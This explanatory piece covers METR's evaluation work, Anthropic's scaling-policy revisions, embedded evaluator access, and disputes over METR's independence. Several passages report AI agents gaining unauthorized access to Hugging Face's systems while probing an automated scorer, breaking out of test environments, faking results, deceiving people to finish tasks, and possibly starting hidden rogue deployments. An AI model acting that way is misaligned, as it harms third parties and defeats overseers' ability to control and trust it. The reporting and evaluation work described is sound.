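Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR that year and led Anthropic's 2026 revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that one aim of the idea was to make a company try very hard to build certain safeguards once it had publicly called a model unsafe without them. Barnes gave a political reason for the idea in 2025, arguing that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and that someone who would oppose a general slowdown might accept a conditional one.

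Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that these policies also served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. In 2024 Barnes praised Anthropic for stating fairly clearly when it would stop. As she remembered it, OpenAI's security section was closer to promising good security than to promising to stop without it.

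Anthropic's policy originally let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

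Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. These reports must cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones, which partly meets Barnes's earlier request. Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't have kept, though they point out that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

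Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The same critic said the AI safety community had put most of its resources into this plan, with METR and similar groups supplying the "ifs", when it should have put them into arguing directly for a slowdown. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had discussed escape clauses from early on (METR had suggested wording for one). He agreed that some of the founding hopes now looked untenable, but thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against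 campaigning for an immediate pause.

Someone at METR, apparently Barnes, replied with a description of the organisation's purpose that did not mention company commitments. METR would keep trying to find out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, look for problems that companies have missed, and be "boring and neutral". If governments became more willing to act, its work could better inform their response. The writer thought this had always been METR's broad aim, but conceded that they might have put more emphasis on conditional commitments in the past.

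That concession seems right. ARC Evals published its outline of these policies within days of announcing its independence, and Barnes spent part of her 2024 interview explaining how to improve them. But she told Filan that policy work took up only about 10% of METR, and most of the staff were building tests that would be useful with or without the commitments. The lack of a binding commitment matters after a bad result, because METR can report that a model is dangerous, but the company or a government still has to decide to do something about it.

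### How Barnes's views changed

In 2023 Barnes argued that someone should check whether a system was safe before anyone built it. She told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the early plans for responsible scaling policies had aimed to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%, which probably meant less than 0.1% for any single release. By then she no longer thought the world was on course for that, and she put the chance that things would broadly go well at about 50%. She thought that designing a rigorous safety case might be a distraction, and that it might be better to get companies to adopt the most basic safeguards, perhaps without time to check that they worked, if this cut the risk from 30% to 20%.

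She had also become less willing to leave knowledge of AI inside the companies. She used to think that publishing the weights of capable models was too dangerous, because nobody can take them back. By 2025 she thought the releases so far had clearly done more good than harm, since independent researchers had used them for safety work. She also thought the companies' security was too weak to keep their models from the best hackers. She had become less worried that METR's results would speed up AI development, because the companies mostly knew already what their models could do, and publishing the results informed everyone else.

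Her timelines remained short but uncertain. In February 2025 she said it wouldn't be surprising if AI could improve itself without human help within two years. In the 2026 interview with Scarfe she put the chance of this happening that year at a low single-digit percentage.

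## Access to AI companies and the dispute over independence

METR can study a company's unreleased models only if the company gives it access. Chris Painter, METR's president, leads its dealings with AI companies and governments. According to METR, he worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology before his Defense Department fellowship. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow. He was METR's policy director in February 2025, when he gave the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, and his team was working out which model abilities should trigger stronger security.

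On 30 September 2026, Painter testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agents that act against people's wishes. In July, agents run by OpenAI had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists three other witnesses, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he declined to appear.

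In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". His written testimony covered the Hugging Face incident, similar behaviour across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results.

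### From single models to whole companies

In 2023, OpenAI didn't let Barnes's team fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version. By October 2025, METR was reviewing Anthropic's own argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reported that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's reviewers still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and they thought the process wouldn't work if a developer tried to manipulate it.

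The following month METR (2025) announced its periodic assessments of whole companies. The first ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Barnes had complained a year earlier that outsiders couldn't see these chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used agents internally.

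METR wanted to know whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded in May that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

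On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours described the models as able to start rogue deployments in pursuit of "their own independent goals". That goes further than METR's evidence, which shows a problem with agents cheating to finish their work but doesn't show agents pursuing plans of their own.

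METR wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. METR said the redactions removed no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR staff have also worked inside companies to test how well the companies monitor their own agents. Rein did this at Anthropic, and a METR employee did it at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. They reported weaknesses at both companies.

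In August METR and Redwood published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had been working on a test scored by an automated program. Cotra, quoted in Platformer, said that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, not for the test answers, so that they could find better ways to undermine it. The scorer wasn't checking the transcripts. METR's search of the agents' activity found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

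OpenAI's influence over the scope of this work drew criticism. In a letter posted by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked the company whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see in their "independent audit". Fortune (2026) cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The magazine argued for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence, which METR cannot do.

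### The terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to starting at once. He cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access.

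The six METR employees are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools on much the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.

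Anthropic has redaction rights, which let it remove non-public information from METR's published report. It can redact only certain categories of sensitive information, set in advance, but it also decides whether a given piece of evidence belongs in one of them. If METR thinks Anthropic has applied a category too broadly, these terms don't provide for an appeal to an outside party.

METR's main protection is its right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Readers then know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it mattered, though they may not learn what it was.

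The terms EconoTimes describes include no end date and no limit on Anthropic's power to withdraw the access. Amodei had called the commitment unilateral, so Anthropic could presumably end it on its own. Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December on what governments could do for such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. That could eventually lead to someone other than Anthropic deciding on access.

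Holding a company's secrets also makes METR a more attractive target for attackers. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had not accessed any sensitive information.

### The November 2026 assessment

The first large study to come from this access was about AI speeding up AI research, the threat model behind RE-Bench. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August, two months before the announcement, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

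METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

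With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of this too.

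A sceptic who had only these public figures could reasonably believe that the acceleration was much smaller. METR had seen more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how large the acceleration was.

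The redactions damage the forecast most. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can at least compare the estimate of past progress with public benchmark scores, but they have to rely much more on METR's judgment for the forecast.

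Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance a few weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists could evaluate the evaluators. She argued that if assessors only deliver verdicts, a company can hire friendly ones without anyone noticing. She thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. She thought the Anthropic assessment fell well short of it.

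METR published a second document on the same day, reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's own view, quoted by Mowshowitz, was that they had.

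METR could say this partly because it had read the private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without METR's access to the private version, the public would have had only the firmer claim that the speedup was below two.

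The results surprised some people at METR. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the results. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the full evidence.

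### The case against METR's independence

The most forceful critic is SE Gyges, who answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) with a flat no. The essay appeared after Amodei's proposal but before Anthropic announced the terms.

Gyges considers METR's closeness to Anthropic the most serious problem, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be useful because METR's disclosure doesn't let readers judge how close any particular assessor is to the people being assessed.

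People also move between METR and the companies. Barnes came from OpenAI, and Kwa apparently left METR for a company. Such moves are common in a field where few people have the necessary skills. They give evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers, but they aren't evidence that anyone has slanted a result.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a handful of METR's staff work on evaluations. That estimate is too low, because METR's list of 24 November names 25 technical staff, but METR is still far smaller than Anthropic. Two and a half full-time people can answer one well-chosen question about a company in eleven weeks, but they can't watch everything the company does.

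Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units they use to charge for their models, and Gyges thinks these would be worth many millions of dollars. METR also has an indirect financial link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. It funded ARC, where METR began, and a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

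The last objection, which Gyges ranks lowest, is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, and a supervisor who finds a crime can have people prosecuted. This objection seems stronger than the ones about friendships or funding, because even a perfectly impartial staff at METR would know that a hostile report might be their last from inside the company.

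### METR's safeguards

METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. It also says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations by their employees or at their direction. Its money comes from donors such as the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. If that included the $10 million from RAND's programme, the $10 million was about a seventh of the total.

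These rules deal well with direct payment but don't fully address Gyges's criticism about indirect funding, because the ban on donations covers people who work for frontier AI companies but not those who invest in them. METR also acknowledges that it uses a significant quantity of free tokens. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can test a company's private models without the company's help, but METR could publish the tokens' value.

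METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers objected that the report relied on a small staff survey and that one of its arguments did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. In November, METR again publicly disagreed with the company, this time over the threshold. Anthropic tolerated the criticism both times, but neither case shows how it would respond to a finding that threatened a major release. The main November estimate was also consistent with Amodei's own warnings that AI was speeding up AI development.

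Part of the dispute is about a role METR had earlier disclaimed. It had said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, that its tests of them were informal pilots, and that it didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other assessors could use. METR also worried about giving the false impression that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

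Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors encouraged that impression, and Gyges blames METR for not correcting it. Cotra partly corrected it in an essay published in her own name nine days after Gyges's. She argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence, much as scientists do. METR's access at Anthropic suits that work reasonably well when the company allows the evidence to be made public, but it doesn't give METR the authority of a bank supervisor.
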